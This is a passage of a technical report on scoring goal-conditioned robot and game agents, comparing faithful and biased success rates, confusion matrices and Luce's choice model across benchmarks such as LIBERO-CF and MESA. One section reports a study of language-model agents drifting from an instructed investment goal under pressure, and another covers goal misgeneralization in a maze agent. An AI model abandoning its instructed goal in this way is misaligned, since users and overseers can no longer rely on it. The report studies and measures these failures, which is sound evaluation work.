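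In the corridor test, the suspected default is D. The evaluator leaves out the 12 episodes that command D, because the two tests would be identical. The other 24 episodes give these results:

| Agent | Reached commanded goal | Reached D | Reached neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Weak | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| Random | 8 | 8 | 8 |

All three agents had the same success rate over the full 36 episodes, but in these episodes each has a different pair of scores. The weak and random agents both reach the commanded goal 8 times and differ only in their scores for D, where the weak agent never stops. The random agent stops at D in a third of these episodes without favouring it, so a default score above zero doesn't by itself show that an agent has a default goal.

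Hou and Zhao changed the instruction but kept the scene the same, and they scored only the commanded task. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of episodes on 40 original LIBERO tasks and 21.4% on 59 changed ones. In 13 of the changed tasks, the robot had to put the usual object somewhere new, such as on the stove instead of the plate, and it failed all 260 episodes. Hou and Zhao conclude that the model never redirects to a new location. They may well be right, but a robot that carried the bowl toward the stove and dropped it would also score 0%. LIBERO already has a test for whether the bowl is on the plate, and running it would help distinguish the two cases.

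### Finding the default

Researchers can usually identify a likely default goal from the training data. LIBERO mostly pairs each scene with one task, so that task is the likely default. Fang and colleagues created a similar imbalance on a physical robot by recording, in most scenes, 20 demonstrations of one task and only one of each alternative.

Frequency is only a guide, because an agent may favour an object for another reason, such as its colour or its distance from the gripper. Evaluators can check which objects it favours by giving a command that leaves the choice open. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies in a scene with four cans, using the instruction "Move any can to the bowl". A conventionally trained policy chose the red can 61% of the time and the black can 36%, leaving 3% for the other two. A policy that learned to move without language before learning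 to use instructions chose each can at least some of the time.

Any can satisfied the vague instruction, so choosing the red one wasn't a mistake. When the instruction named a particular can, both policies shifted toward it. An evaluator can use a preference under a vague command to identify a possible default goal, but needs a conflicting command to test whether the agent pursues that goal against instructions.

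Empty and meaningless commands can also reveal a default, although they are more likely to disrupt the model. Fang and colleagues recorded where π0.5 grasped in 50 trials. With the usual instruction, its grasps clustered tightly around the usual object. With no instruction, they still centred mostly on that object. When the instruction named another object, the grasps were spread around both.

Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with random sentences about volcanoes, umbrellas and the like. On LIBERO-Spatial, four models still completed the scene's usual task in 37.4% to 75.2% of trials. On LIBERO-Goal, which has ten tasks, they completed the original task in only 4.0% to 12.0% of trials, but a robot that always performed the same task would score about the same.

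The evaluator should choose the default goal before scoring the test episodes. Over 20 episodes, an agent that reaches one of five goals at random will reach each goal 4 times on average, but it will usually reach at least one of them 6 or more times. An evaluator who picked the most common wrong goal afterwards could mistake this for a preference. Using one set of episodes to find the default and another to score it avoids the problem.

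### Faithful and biased scores

Fang and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERO-CF, is the fullest example of paired scoring. ("CF" stands for "counterfactual".) It keeps LIBERO's scenes but gives the robot other feasible instructions, in four suites with 50 tasks in total and 50 trials per task. The *faithful* score is for the instructed task, and the *biased* score is for the task that the robot learned in that scene. The pairs below are faithful and biased success rates, in percent:

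| Suite | Tasks | New target | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial | 15 | An object that was only background in training | 1.1 / 80.7 | 34.4 / 19.1 | 24.4 / 56.9 |
| CF-Object | 10 | A different object | 0.0 / 97.6 | 0.0 / 45.0 | 5.8 / 66.8 |
| CF-Long | 10 | New targets in a longer job | 0.2 / 54.4 | 1.1 / 63.1 | 15.8 / 50.4 |
| CF-OOD | 15 | An object absent from the robot's fine-tuning | 0.1 / 81.7 | 2.7 / 52.9 | 6.9 / 69.6 |
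| Average of suites | | | 0.4 / 78.6 | 9.6 / 45.0 | 13.2 / 60.9 |

OpenVLA-OFT achieved the commanded goal in 0.4% of trials and the default goal in 78.6%, so it usually completed a task, but the wrong one. With only the 0.4% figure, a reader couldn't rule out that the robot could barely grip anything.

How often a model falls back on the default task depends on the scene, which the averages don't show. On CF-Spatial, π0 completed the instructed task more often than the default one, but on CF-Object it never completed the instructed task. A fourth model, X-VLA, varied even more, scoring 47.6% faithful and 9.1% biased on CF-Long but 0.0% and 50.2% on CF-Object. A single label such as "follows instructions" or "has collapsed" wouldn't describe either model well.

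Fang and colleagues also report the grounding rate, the share of trials in which the gripper touches the relevant object, for both tasks. Averaged over the suites, π0.5 touched the instructed object in 30.8% of trials and the old task's object in 65.6%. Its success rate was 43% of its grounding rate on the instructed task (13.2 / 30.8) and 93% on the old task (60.9 / 65.6). Some of the contacts may have been accidental, but the gap suggests that π0.5 was also worse at the new tasks when it tried them.

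The two grounding rates can add up to more than 100%, because a gripper can touch both objects in one trial. On CF-Spatial, π0 touched the instructed object in 70.9% of trials and the old one in 37.1%, for a total of 108.0%. It therefore touched both in at least 8.0% of trials and at most 37.1%. If it touched both in 37.1%, it touched neither in 29.1%. Reporting how many trials had each of the four outcomes (instructed object only, old object only, both or neither) would remove this uncertainty.

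The success tests for the two goals can also overlap, especially when the commanded task is part of the default one. Fang and colleagues trained a physical robot to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When they asked for only the apple, it put both on the tray in 8 of 10 trials. A test that ended each trial as soon as the apple was on the tray would count all 10 as successes. The test for the commanded goal therefore has to give the robot enough time to add the banana and then check that it hasn't.

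### What the default costs

A high biased score doesn't show how many successes the default costs. When Fang and colleagues removed the usual object, average success on CF-Spatial doubled, but the three models changed in different ways:

| Model | Touched instructed object, usual object present | Touched instructed object, usual object removed | Success, usual object present | Success, usual object removed |
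|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% | 31.9% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% | 92.7% | 34.4% | 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% | 68.5% | 24.4% | 54.4% |

OpenVLA-OFT had completed the old task in 80.7% of trials, but removing the old object raised its success on the instructed task by only 13.3 percentage points. It still touched the instructed object in less than a third of trials. It may have kept reaching for the old object's position or had trouble recognizing the instructed one. π0.5 had completed the old task less often, in 56.9% of trials, but its success on the instructed task rose by 30.0 points, so the old object was probably causing more failures for π0.5 than for OpenVLA-OFT. With the old object gone, π0 nearly always touched the right object but failed in almost half of its trials, so most of its remaining failures were probably in handling the object.

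Evaluators also need both scores to judge an attempt to fix the problem. Fang and colleagues propose a method that calculates the robot's next movement with and without the instruction, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without).

If ω is 1, the robot moves as it normally would with the instruction. The experiments used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5. The simplest version of the method, which uses the same model for both calculations, mostly made π0 worse at finishing the old task without making it any better at finishing the new one. π0's biased success rate fell from 45.0% to 27.6%, but its faithful success rate stayed at 9.6%. It still touched the old object in 59.3% of trials, compared with 63.0% before.

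π0.5 did better when a separately trained model made the calculation without the instruction. Its biased success rate fell from 60.9% to 36.2%, and its faithful success rate rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. Even then, the 8.5-point gain on the commanded task was only about a third of the 24.7-point fall on the old one. If few trials passed both tests, most of the trials that no longer completed the old task completed neither task.

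### Replacing the target object

Some of LIBERO-CF's new tasks use unfamiliar objects or need several steps, so a robot could fail them for lack of skill. Such failures are less likely in Jiang and colleagues' October 2026 test, which changed only the object named in the instruction. In simulation, every instruction was to put a grocery item in a basket, and the training data included all the alternative items.

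Instead of contact, they recorded whether the robot made a committed approach or an attempt to handle each object. They tested four models in simulation and two of them on physical robots in six scenes. The results, in percent of trials, were:

| Setting | Model | Approached commanded | Completed commanded | Approached original | Completed original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
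| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Physical | π0.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| Physical | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change, but they still went to the original target.

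In simulation, the two approach rates total between 97.8% and 99.5% for every model. This measure therefore left fewer trials unclear than contact did in LIBERO-CF, probably because an agent is less likely to make a committed approach by accident than to touch an object by accident.

The table also gives some evidence about skill. In simulation, π0.5 completed the task about 88% of the time when it approached the commanded object (11.5 / 13.0) and about 80% of the time when it approached the original one (69.5 / 86.5). Its low success rate on the commanded task therefore came mainly from choosing the wrong object. However, the objects it switched to may have been the easiest to handle, which would inflate the 88%. On the physical robot, it completed the task in only about half of the trials in which it approached the commanded object, compared with 92% for the original, so a lack of skill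 may have contributed there.

In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues replaced every object name in the instruction with a random noun. GR00T N1.7 still completed the original task in 94.4% of trials, FastWAM in 92.6% and LingBot-VA in 83.4%. These rates are close to those in the last column above, so for these three models, naming another object on the table prevented the original task hardly more often than using a random noun such as "volcano".

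π0.5 was different. It completed the original task in 96.6% of trials with random nouns, but in only 69.5% when the instruction named another visible object. That is a fall of 27.1 points, although it completed the commanded task in only 11.5% of trials. The command influenced what π0.5 did much more often than it produced the right result, and the faithful score alone would miss most of that influence.

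### Proxy return

Paired scoring also works for agents that earn rewards instead of passing a success test. The *proxy return* is the total reward an agent would have earned if a proxy goal had been the intended one. To calculate it, the evaluator scores the same episodes again with the proxy goal's reward function.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this method with a simulated mouse that searched for cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner during training, so "go to the corner" was a proxy goal. The mouse received no commands, so the intended goal of reaching the cheese took the place of a commanded one. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are *distinguishing levels*, in which pursuing the proxy goal can reduce the agent's reward under the intended goal. The exceptions presumably include mazes where the cheese lies on the way to the corner.

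They compared three scores. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner should have a high return in ordinary mazes, a low return in distinguishing ones, and a high proxy return in distinguishing ones. If the mouse got lost whenever the cheese moved, its proxy return would be low too. If it had never learned to navigate, its return in ordinary mazes would also be low. The return in ordinary mazes therefore measures competence, much as the original LIBERO tasks do for robots.

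With standard training on randomly generated mazes, the agents behaved as if they were pursuing the proxy goal when distinguishing levels were rare. In the corner maze, they did so until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In another maze, where the proxy goal was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough to prevent this behavior.

A proxy goal can be harder to separate from the intended one, as in a third environment where the mouse had to collect keys and use them to open chests. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible. Distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that valued keys for their own sake would keep collecting them after it had enough. Collecting the first few keys is weak evidence of its goal because it needs them to open chests. Counting only the surplus keys would give a clearer default score.

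### Goal drift in language-model agents

A language-model agent usually receives its goal as text before it starts work, and later messages may lead it to pursue a different one. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this in a simulated investment firm. In one version, they told the agent to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The agent then received emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and news about competitors' success that pressured it to pursue profit without directly ordering it to change its goal.

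The researchers knew which competing goal to look for because they had chosen it. They divided the stocks into one group that fitted the commanded goal and another that fitted the competing goal. For each run, they calculated φ, the money invested in the first group divided by all the money available to invest. The *goal drift* score compares a run under pressure with a baseline run without it:

goal drift = φ_baseline − φ_pressure, or 0 if the difference is negative.

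If the agent puts 80% of its money into suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its goal drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The baseline matters because an agent that puts 60% into suitable stocks in both runs may be a poor investor, but its goal drift is 0.

However, a score of 0.2 doesn't show what happened to the missing 20%. The agent may have bought stocks that fitted the competing goal or left the money unspent, which Arike and colleagues also count as drift. They had reminded the agent to invest most of its budget, so leaving it unspent was a failure to follow instructions, but it isn't evidence that the agent adopted the competing goal. Reporting the share invested in each group of stocks would separate the two cases, as the faithful and biased scores do for robots.

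Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, drift was between 0.51 and 0.93 when the commanded goal was profit and the pressure favoured lower emissions. When they swapped the two goals, drift was between 0.25 and 0.37. The swap is a useful check because agents that simply preferred low emissions, whatever they were told, would have drifted in only one direction. A more forceful prompt that told the agent to ignore the competing goal reduced drift for every model. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens in the most difficult setting.

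In other runs, Arike and colleagues told the agent to pursue the competing goal temporarily and then return to its main one. For these runs, they also measured drift through inaction, which is the share of the final portfolio still in the old stocks minus the same share in the baseline run. An agent can score badly on this measure by failing to sell the old stocks, even if it buys nothing unsuitable.

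Both scores set negative differences to zero for each pair of runs before averaging over 20 pairs. This turns random variation into apparent drift. Suppose pressure has no effect, and the differences in four pairs of runs happen to be +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1. Their average is 0, but if we set the negative ones to zero first, the average is 0.05. More runs don't solve the problem, because every new pair adds either zero or a positive number.

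If the differences follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, the expected drift score is

σ / √(2π), or about 0.4σ.

For example, if φ varies independently from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.1, σ is about 0.14 and the expected score is 0.056. Averaging the 20 signed differences first, and setting the average to zero only if it is negative, would reduce the expected score to about 0.013.

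This kind of noise couldn't plausibly explain scores of 0.25 or more, because σ would have to be above 0.6. It matters more for agents that score close to zero, and it can make an erratic agent appear to drift more than a consistent one. The simplest fix is to report the average of the signed differences.

### Defaults that nobody named

Paired scores can't identify a default that the evaluator didn't think of. Suppose the evaluator of the corridor test wrongly suspects that F is the default, and therefore commands only D and N. The default agent now reaches the commanded goal in 12 of 24 episodes and the weak agent in 8, and neither ever goes to F. The default agent therefore looks like the better of two agents without a default, and its 12 stops at D under the command N look like ordinary failures.

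If a large share of episodes pass neither test, this may have happened. On LIBERO-CF, X-VLA's average success rates were 13.8% for the instructed task and 39.3% for the old one, so at least 46.9% of trials passed neither test. In those trials, the robot may have dropped the right object or gone to an object that neither test checks. Plotting where it grasped, as Fang and colleagues did for π0.5, could reveal an unexpected cluster.

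Evaluators could also look for situations in which an agent does unusually badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did something similar during training, using a program that favours levels where the agent has high *regret*, meaning that its return is far below the best possible. The program doesn't need a specification of the proxy goal. In the corner maze, every version of this method prevented the agent from learning the proxy when only 1% of the underlying levels distinguished it from the true goal, while standard training failed at that percentage. High regret can also mean that the agent got lost, so an evaluator using this method to find default goals would still have to check where the agent went.

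## Confusion matrices between commanded and reached goals

A *confusion matrix* is a table with a row for each commanded goal and a column for each goal the agent might reach, plus a column for "none". It counts arrivals at every goal, so an evaluator doesn't have to guess the agent's default goal in advance.

### Building and reading the matrix

Each episode adds 1 to one cell. The command determines the row, and the rule for assigning episodes to goals determines the column. If a corridor agent receives the command F but stops at D, the evaluator adds 1 to row F, column D. After the last episode, the evaluator divides each cell by the number of episodes in its row, so that every row adds to 100%.

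These are the matrices for the three corridor agents, with successes in bold:

| Agent | Commanded goal | Reached D | Reached N | Reached F | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | D | **100%** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Default | N | 100% | **0%** | 0% | 0% |
| Default | F | 100% | 0% | **0%** | 0% |
| Weak | D | **33%** | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Weak | N | 0% | **33%** | 0% | 67% |
| Weak | F | 0% | 0% | **33%** | 67% |
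| Random | D | **33%** | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Random | N | 33% | **33%** | 33% | 0% |
| Random | F | 33% | 33% | **33%** | 0% |

The bold diagonal gives the success rate for each command. It averages 33% for all three agents, so their overall success rates are equal. The other cells differ between agents. The default agent has one full column because it goes to D whatever the command. All of the weak agent's failures are in the "none" column, so it never completed a wrong goal. The random agent always reaches a goal, and it reaches each one equally often whatever the command.

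Comparing rows also shows whether the command affected where the agent went. The default agent's three rows are identical, and so are the random agent's, because the command had no effect on either. The weak agent's rows differ, which shows that it responded to the command even though it failed two thirds of the time.

Dividing each count by its row total removes the effect of how often the evaluator gives each command. If 30 of the 36 commands were D, the default agent's success rate would rise to 83%, but its matrix wouldn't change. The rows for N and F would contain three episodes each, so for a less consistent agent, a single episode could move a cell by 33 percentage points.

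### The default share

The *default share* summarizes the column that matters most for default-goal collapse. It is the fraction of episodes with a non-default command that end at the default goal:

default share = (episodes commanding another goal that end at D) / (episodes commanding another goal).

The default share is 100% for the default agent, 0% for the weak agent and 33% for the random agent. The random agent's share is the baseline for three goals. With ten goals, an agent that chose a goal at random and always reached it would have a default share of 10%, so a share of 33% would be evidence of a preference.

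In a simulated test by Jiang and colleagues, where every command named a different object from the usual one, all four models had default shares of at least 69.5%.

A single matrix can hide the default, however, when the usual object differs from scene to scene. Suppose there are ten scenes, each with its own usual grocery item, and a robot always takes the usual item. In every scene, the evaluator commands each of the other nine items equally often. In a matrix that covers all ten scenes and has a column for each item, the diagonal is zero and every other cell is about 11%. No column stands out, although the default share is 100%. To show the default, the evaluator could make a separate matrix for each scene or add a column for "the usual item in this scene".

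### A row for no command

An evaluator can add a row to the matrix for episodes in which the agent receives no command. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, did this with LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one kitchen. After every step, they ran the success tests for all ten tasks, so there were eleven possible outcomes, the ten tasks and "none". They gave each of six models an empty instruction in 200 starting states.

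π0.5 completed one of the ten tasks in 94.0% of these episodes, most often putting the bowl on the plate. It completed the task that the benchmark had assigned to the episode in only 9.0%, so an ordinary success rate would have made it look nearly incapable. Two versions of GR00T N1.7 completed a task in 43.5% and 63.0% of episodes, but they favoured different tasks. Jang and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on the model and its training rather than on the scene.

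A model can show a preference in this row and still have a low default share. When Jang and colleagues gave the two GR00T versions the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen, the models completed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes, and any other task in at most about 1%. The models have default goals when nobody tells them what to do, but in this kitchen a clear instruction almost always overrides those goals.

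### MESA and the language following rate

A full matrix can be too large to print for every model, so some researchers reduce it to one number. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of simulated tabletop tasks for one-armed and two-armed robots, and records both correct and incorrect completions.

Each scene in the benchmark is designed so that the robot can't infer its task from the objects alone. The object and destination for the commanded task are placed first. Other objects that went to one of the scene's destinations in training are then added, along with other destinations for the objects in the scene. Every test scene therefore allows several plausible tasks, and each has its own arrangement. As a check, π0.5 was given random instructions from the benchmark, and its success rate dropped substantially.

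For each scene, they also list the *distractor tasks*, other tasks the robot could complete there. In one example, the command is to open a box, put an apple in it and close it. The table also holds a bell pepper, a bottle of water, a tomato, a squash, a tray and a pan. The list has 17 tasks, such as putting the tomato in the box or the apple on the tray. One of them, putting the pan on itself, is impossible, which leaves 16.

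If a robot fails the commanded task, the simulator checks whether it completed a distractor task instead. The *language following rate* is

L = S / (S + D),

where S is the rate of correct completion and D is the rate of distractor completion. L is therefore the share of correct completions among all the episodes in which the robot completed some feasible task.

An agent's chance level depends on how many tasks are feasible. In the scene with the apple, a robot that completed one of the 17 possible tasks at random would have an L of about 6%. In practice, its L for that command would probably be lower, because opening and closing a box is harder than putting a tomato on a tray.

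Wilcox and colleagues print S and L but not D, which we can recover by rearranging the formula:

D = S / L − S.

The results below are for two-armed tasks, first familiar ones and then ones with object categories that the robots never saw in training on this benchmark. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Objects | S | L | D | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
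| π0.5 | Familiar | 68.7% | 92.9% | 5% | 26% |
| π0.5 | New categories | 18.6% | 28.7% | 46% | 35% |
| GR00T N1.6 | Familiar | 47.0% | 87.7% | 7% | 46% |
| GR00T N1.6 | New categories | 26.1% | 55.6% | 21% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Familiar | 41.2% | 73.2% | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | New categories | 52.4% | 79.5% | 14% | 34% |

This calculation assumes that Wilcox and colleagues pooled all the episodes in each set before computing L, instead of averaging L over tasks. Their confidence intervals support this assumption. On new categories, each trained robot policy had 850 episodes, and π0.5 completed a task in about 550 of them (S + D = 65%). Pooling 550 completed tasks would give an interval about as wide as the one reported for π0.5's L, which runs from 25.1% to 32.6%.

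π0.5's success rate was 50 percentage points lower on the new categories than on the familiar tasks. Its rate of distractor completion was about 41 points higher, while the share of episodes with neither outcome was only about 9 points higher. So most of the difference came from finishing wrong tasks. The two sets contain different tasks, so the comparison is approximate, but the success rate alone would have given no hint of it.

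On the new categories, GR00T N1.6 completed a task, either the commanded one or a distractor, in 47% of episodes, compared with 65% for π0.5. It still completed the commanded task more often, because it completed fewer than half as many distractor tasks. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that GR00T may recognize unfamiliar objects better because training on robot data left its vision-and-language component unchanged.

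GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose language model, controlled the robot without any training on these tasks. It did no worse with new categories than with familiar ones, as expected, since it had not been trained on either set in the benchmark. It had only 170 episodes with new categories, so its figures are less precise.

### What the language following rate leaves out

For the corridor agents, L depends on whether the evaluator includes the default goal among the commands:

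| Agent | L, all 36 episodes | L, only N and F commanded | Default share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.33 | 0 | 100% |
| Weak | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33% |

Over all the episodes, L can't distinguish the default agent from the random one. Over the held-out commands, it separates all three agents.

Even then, L doesn't show where the agent goes when it misses the commanded goal. Suppose another agent has learned N and F the wrong way round, so that it goes to F when commanded to reach N and vice versa. Its L on these commands is 0, the same as the default agent's, but its default share is 0% because it never goes to D. This agent responds to the commands perfectly consistently and might only need to relearn what the two names mean, whereas the default agent would have to learn to use the command at all.

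L also ignores every episode without a completed task, so the weak agent gets a perfect score although it fails two thirds of the time. L should therefore appear beside the success rate. Wilcox and colleagues note that an episode with no completed task is ambiguous, since the robot may have chosen the wrong object, failed to carry out the right task, or both.

Finally, some wrong completions are partly right. In *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026), a robot sees demonstrations of putting a yellow cube on a yellow plate and a green cube on a green plate, and then has to put the yellow cube on the green plate. It may instead repeat a demonstrated combination, putting either the yellow cube on the yellow plate (right object, wrong destination) or the green cube on the green plate (wrong object, right destination). L would treat both outcomes the same, while a matrix with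 a column for each combination of cube and plate would separate them.

### Repeated and scattered confusions

Wilcox and colleagues also published confusion matrices for two of their one-armed robot policies, π0.5 and a much weaker *diffusion policy*. The diffusion policy produces movements by gradually refining random noise and had no earlier training on other robot data. In each matrix, the rows are the objects the robot should have picked up, and the columns are the objects it picked up when it completed a distractor task.

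π0.5 repeated a small number of mistakes, mostly between objects that look alike. For example, it often picked up an apple when the instruction named a tomato or a peach. The diffusion policy's mistakes were spread more evenly over the matrix, although it also often took an apple for a tomato. Wilcox and colleagues interpret π0.5's errors as reasonable attempts to find the right object, and the diffusion policy's as closer to grabbing objects at random.

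The published matrices are better for finding pairs of similar objects than for finding an object the robot takes by default. To save space, Wilcox and colleagues selected the 15 largest entries from each matrix and kept only the rows and columns of the objects involved. If a robot took the apple in 5% of episodes under every one of 70 commands, that would be a clear preference, but each entry might be too small to be selected. Printing the column totals of the full matrix would reveal the preference.

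The objects also vary between scenes. If apples appear in twice as many scenes as limes, a robot that grabs objects at random will take about twice as many apples, and apples will look like the robot's default choice. To correct for this, the evaluator can divide each entry by the number of episodes in which that column's object was on the table.

### When clumsiness hides confusion

π0.5 was confused more often than the diffusion policy, despite being the far better robot. On familiar one-armed tasks, its success rate was 62.8% and its L was 87.6%, so it completed a distractor task in about 9% of episodes. The diffusion policy's success rate was 1.6% and its L was 18.9%, which implies distractor completion of only about 7%. Wilcox and colleagues explain that π0.5 is better at grasping and placing, so when it chooses the wrong object, it usually finishes the wrong task. A clumsy robot that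 makes the same choice may drop the object, and the matrix records "none".

The same problem affects the default share. Suppose a corridor agent always heads for D but reaches it in only 4 of every 12 episodes and stops halfway in the rest. Every row of its matrix has 33% under D and 67% under "none". Its default share is 33%, the same as the random agent's, although it never heads for any other goal. If it learned to walk the whole distance, its default share would triple to 100% without any change in which goal it pursued. A rise in default share during training can therefore reflect improving skill.

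One remedy is to count only episodes that reached some goal. The clumsy agent reached a goal in 8 of its episodes with a non-default command, and all 8 reached D, so its share is 100%. The random agent's share is still 33%. L also counts only completed tasks, so it identifies the clumsy agent correctly, with a score of 0 on the held-out commands. But like counts of lifts, this method exaggerates a preference if the agent is better at completing its default goal than the others.

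Counting only completions can also leave very little data. In 500 one-armed episodes with objects in unfamiliar positions, the diffusion policy succeeded 5 times. Its L of 11.4% is based on about 44 completed tasks, so the 95% interval is wide, from 5.0% to 24.0%. If an agent completes nothing, L is undefined.

Another remedy is to assign episodes by an earlier event, such as the first contact. With an empty instruction, SmolVLA completed a task in only 2.5% of Jang and colleagues' 200 episodes, so a matrix of completed tasks would put nearly all of them under "none". But its gripper touched the stove first in 198 episodes, so a matrix of first contacts would put 99% of them in the stove column. Contact this consistent is unlikely to be accidental.

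### Tables of items in Minecraft

Before these robot studies, researchers used a graded version of the confusion matrix in the video game Minecraft. An agent can collect several kinds of item in one episode, so the researchers recorded how many of each it collected under each prompt instead of assigning the episode to one goal.

VPT is an agent that learned from 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos. Its developers tested a version that also received text, and compared how much dirt, wood and seed it collected under different prompts. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, trained VPT further to follow text and short video clips. They repeated the comparison with ten episodes of two and a half minutes for each prompt. One column of their results, for dirt, looked like this:

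| Prompt | Average dirt collected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 | 2.8 to 5.0 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 | 5.7 to 12.7 |
| Several requests for dirt in one prompt | 26.7 | 19.9 to 33.5 |

The rows of such a table don't add up to 100%, and comparing items within a row is misleading because some are easier to collect than others. Reading down a column makes more sense, because it shows whether the agent collects more of an item when the prompt asks for it than under other prompts, as it does here. The 3.9 under "dig as far as possible" isn't necessarily a mistake, since digging produces dirt.

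A row without a prompt again helps identify default behaviour. Given the relevant text prompt, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt as VPT without a prompt, but travelled only 4.3 times as far. Lifshitz and colleagues suspect that travelling is comparatively easy because VPT already runs around and explores by default. Under unrelated prompts, STEVE-1 collected less of an item than unprompted VPT, so it wasn't collecting more of everything.

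Graded counts also help with clumsy agents. An agent that digs badly may collect only two pieces of dirt when asked for dirt, but if it collects none under other prompts, the table still shows that it responded to the command.

Lifshitz and colleagues also made a matrix of success rates for 11 prompts and 11 tasks, judging success by watching the videos. The largest entry was on the diagonal except in three cases, where the agent broke wood more than leaves, explored more than it swam, and swam more than it went underwater. Some of these goals overlap, much as D lies on the way to N. An agent usually has to swim before it can go underwater, so an episode can count for both. When they instead used an automatic score of how closely each video matched each goal, there were only two exceptions, and one of them, a confusion of digging with getting dirt, was not among the first three.

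After a video prompt of someone punching a cow, STEVE-1 might run to the nearest animal and punch that instead. This is one of its most common mistakes, and Lifshitz and colleagues relate it to goal misgeneralization. It would be hard to see in any of these tables. If the matrix had a column for each species, the errors would be scattered across columns according to which animal was closest. An extra column for "the nearest animal" would group them.

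## Separating a pull toward one goal from confusion between similar goals

A robot that brings a peach when the user asked for an apple may have confused two similar fruits, or it may tend to take peaches whatever the command. Wilcox and colleagues found that π0.5 mostly mixed up objects that look alike, but one cell of a confusion matrix isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. The rest of the matrix can help, because resemblance should cause errors in both directions, whereas a preference should concentrate them in one column.

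The table shows two invented robots, with results in percent of the episodes that ended at some goal:

| Robot | Commanded | Took apple | Took peach | Took pan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confused | Apple | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| Confused | Peach | 32 | 64 | 4 |
| Confused | Pan | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Biased | Apple | 63 | 31 | 6 |
| Biased | Peach | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| Biased | Pan | 6 | 31 | 63 |

Both robots take the peach in about a third of the episodes where the user asked for the apple. The confused robot takes the apple just as often when asked for the peach, but rarely mixes up the pan with either fruit. The biased robot almost never takes the apple when asked for the peach, and it takes the peach as often when asked for the pan as when asked for the apple. A real robot may do some of both, so an evaluator needs to estimate each.

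### Luce's choice model

Psychologists faced the same problem when they asked people to identify sounds. A listener who often answers "d" may find it hard to tell "d" from "g", or may just favour the answer "d". In 1963, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a model with a separate number for each explanation. For an agent with n possible goals, the probability of reaching goal j under command i would be

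P(j | i) = b_j · s_ij / (b_1 · s_i1 + b_2 · s_i2 + … + b_n · s_in).

Here b_j is the *bias* toward goal j, which is the same under every command, and s_ij is the *similarity* of goals i and j. Similarity is symmetric (s_ij = s_ji), and every goal has similarity 1 with itself. Only the ratios between biases matter, because doubling all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Applying this model to goal-conditioned agents is this report's suggestion, not an established practice.

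With two goals, we can calculate both numbers by hand. The odds of a wrong outcome under each command are

P(peach | apple) / P(apple | apple) = (b_peach / b_apple) · s

P(apple | peach) / P(peach | peach) = (b_apple / b_peach) · s.

Multiplying these odds cancels the biases and leaves s². Dividing the odds for the apple command by those for the peach command cancels the similarity and leaves (b_peach / b_apple)².

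Suppose an agent told to go to the apple ends at the apple in 60% of episodes and at the peach in 40%, while an agent told to go to the peach ends at the peach in 90% and at the apple in 10%. Then s² is (40/60) · (10/90), or 0.074, so the similarity is 0.27. The squared bias is (40/60) / (10/90), or 6, so the bias toward the peach is about 2.4 to 1. Without bias, a similarity of 0.27 would produce errors in 21% of episodes under either command. The bias raises the error rate to 40% for the apple command and lowers it to 10% for the peach command.

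Data from human listeners show why one row can mislead. In *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, Miller and Nicely (1955) played syllables through noise to a small group of listeners. In one test with six consonants, the listeners heard "ga" as "da" 147 times and correctly only 94 times, which looks like a strong preference for "da". But they also heard "da" as "ga" 117 times and correctly 200 times. The formulas give a similarity of 0.96 and a bias toward "da" of only 1.6 to 1. The listeners favoured "da" somewhat, but their main problem was that they could barely tell the two sounds apart.

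### Unfinished episodes and empty cells

Before applying the model to an agent, the evaluator has to set aside the episodes that ended at "none". "None" is never a commanded goal, so it has a column in the matrix but no row, and its similarity to a goal has no meaning.

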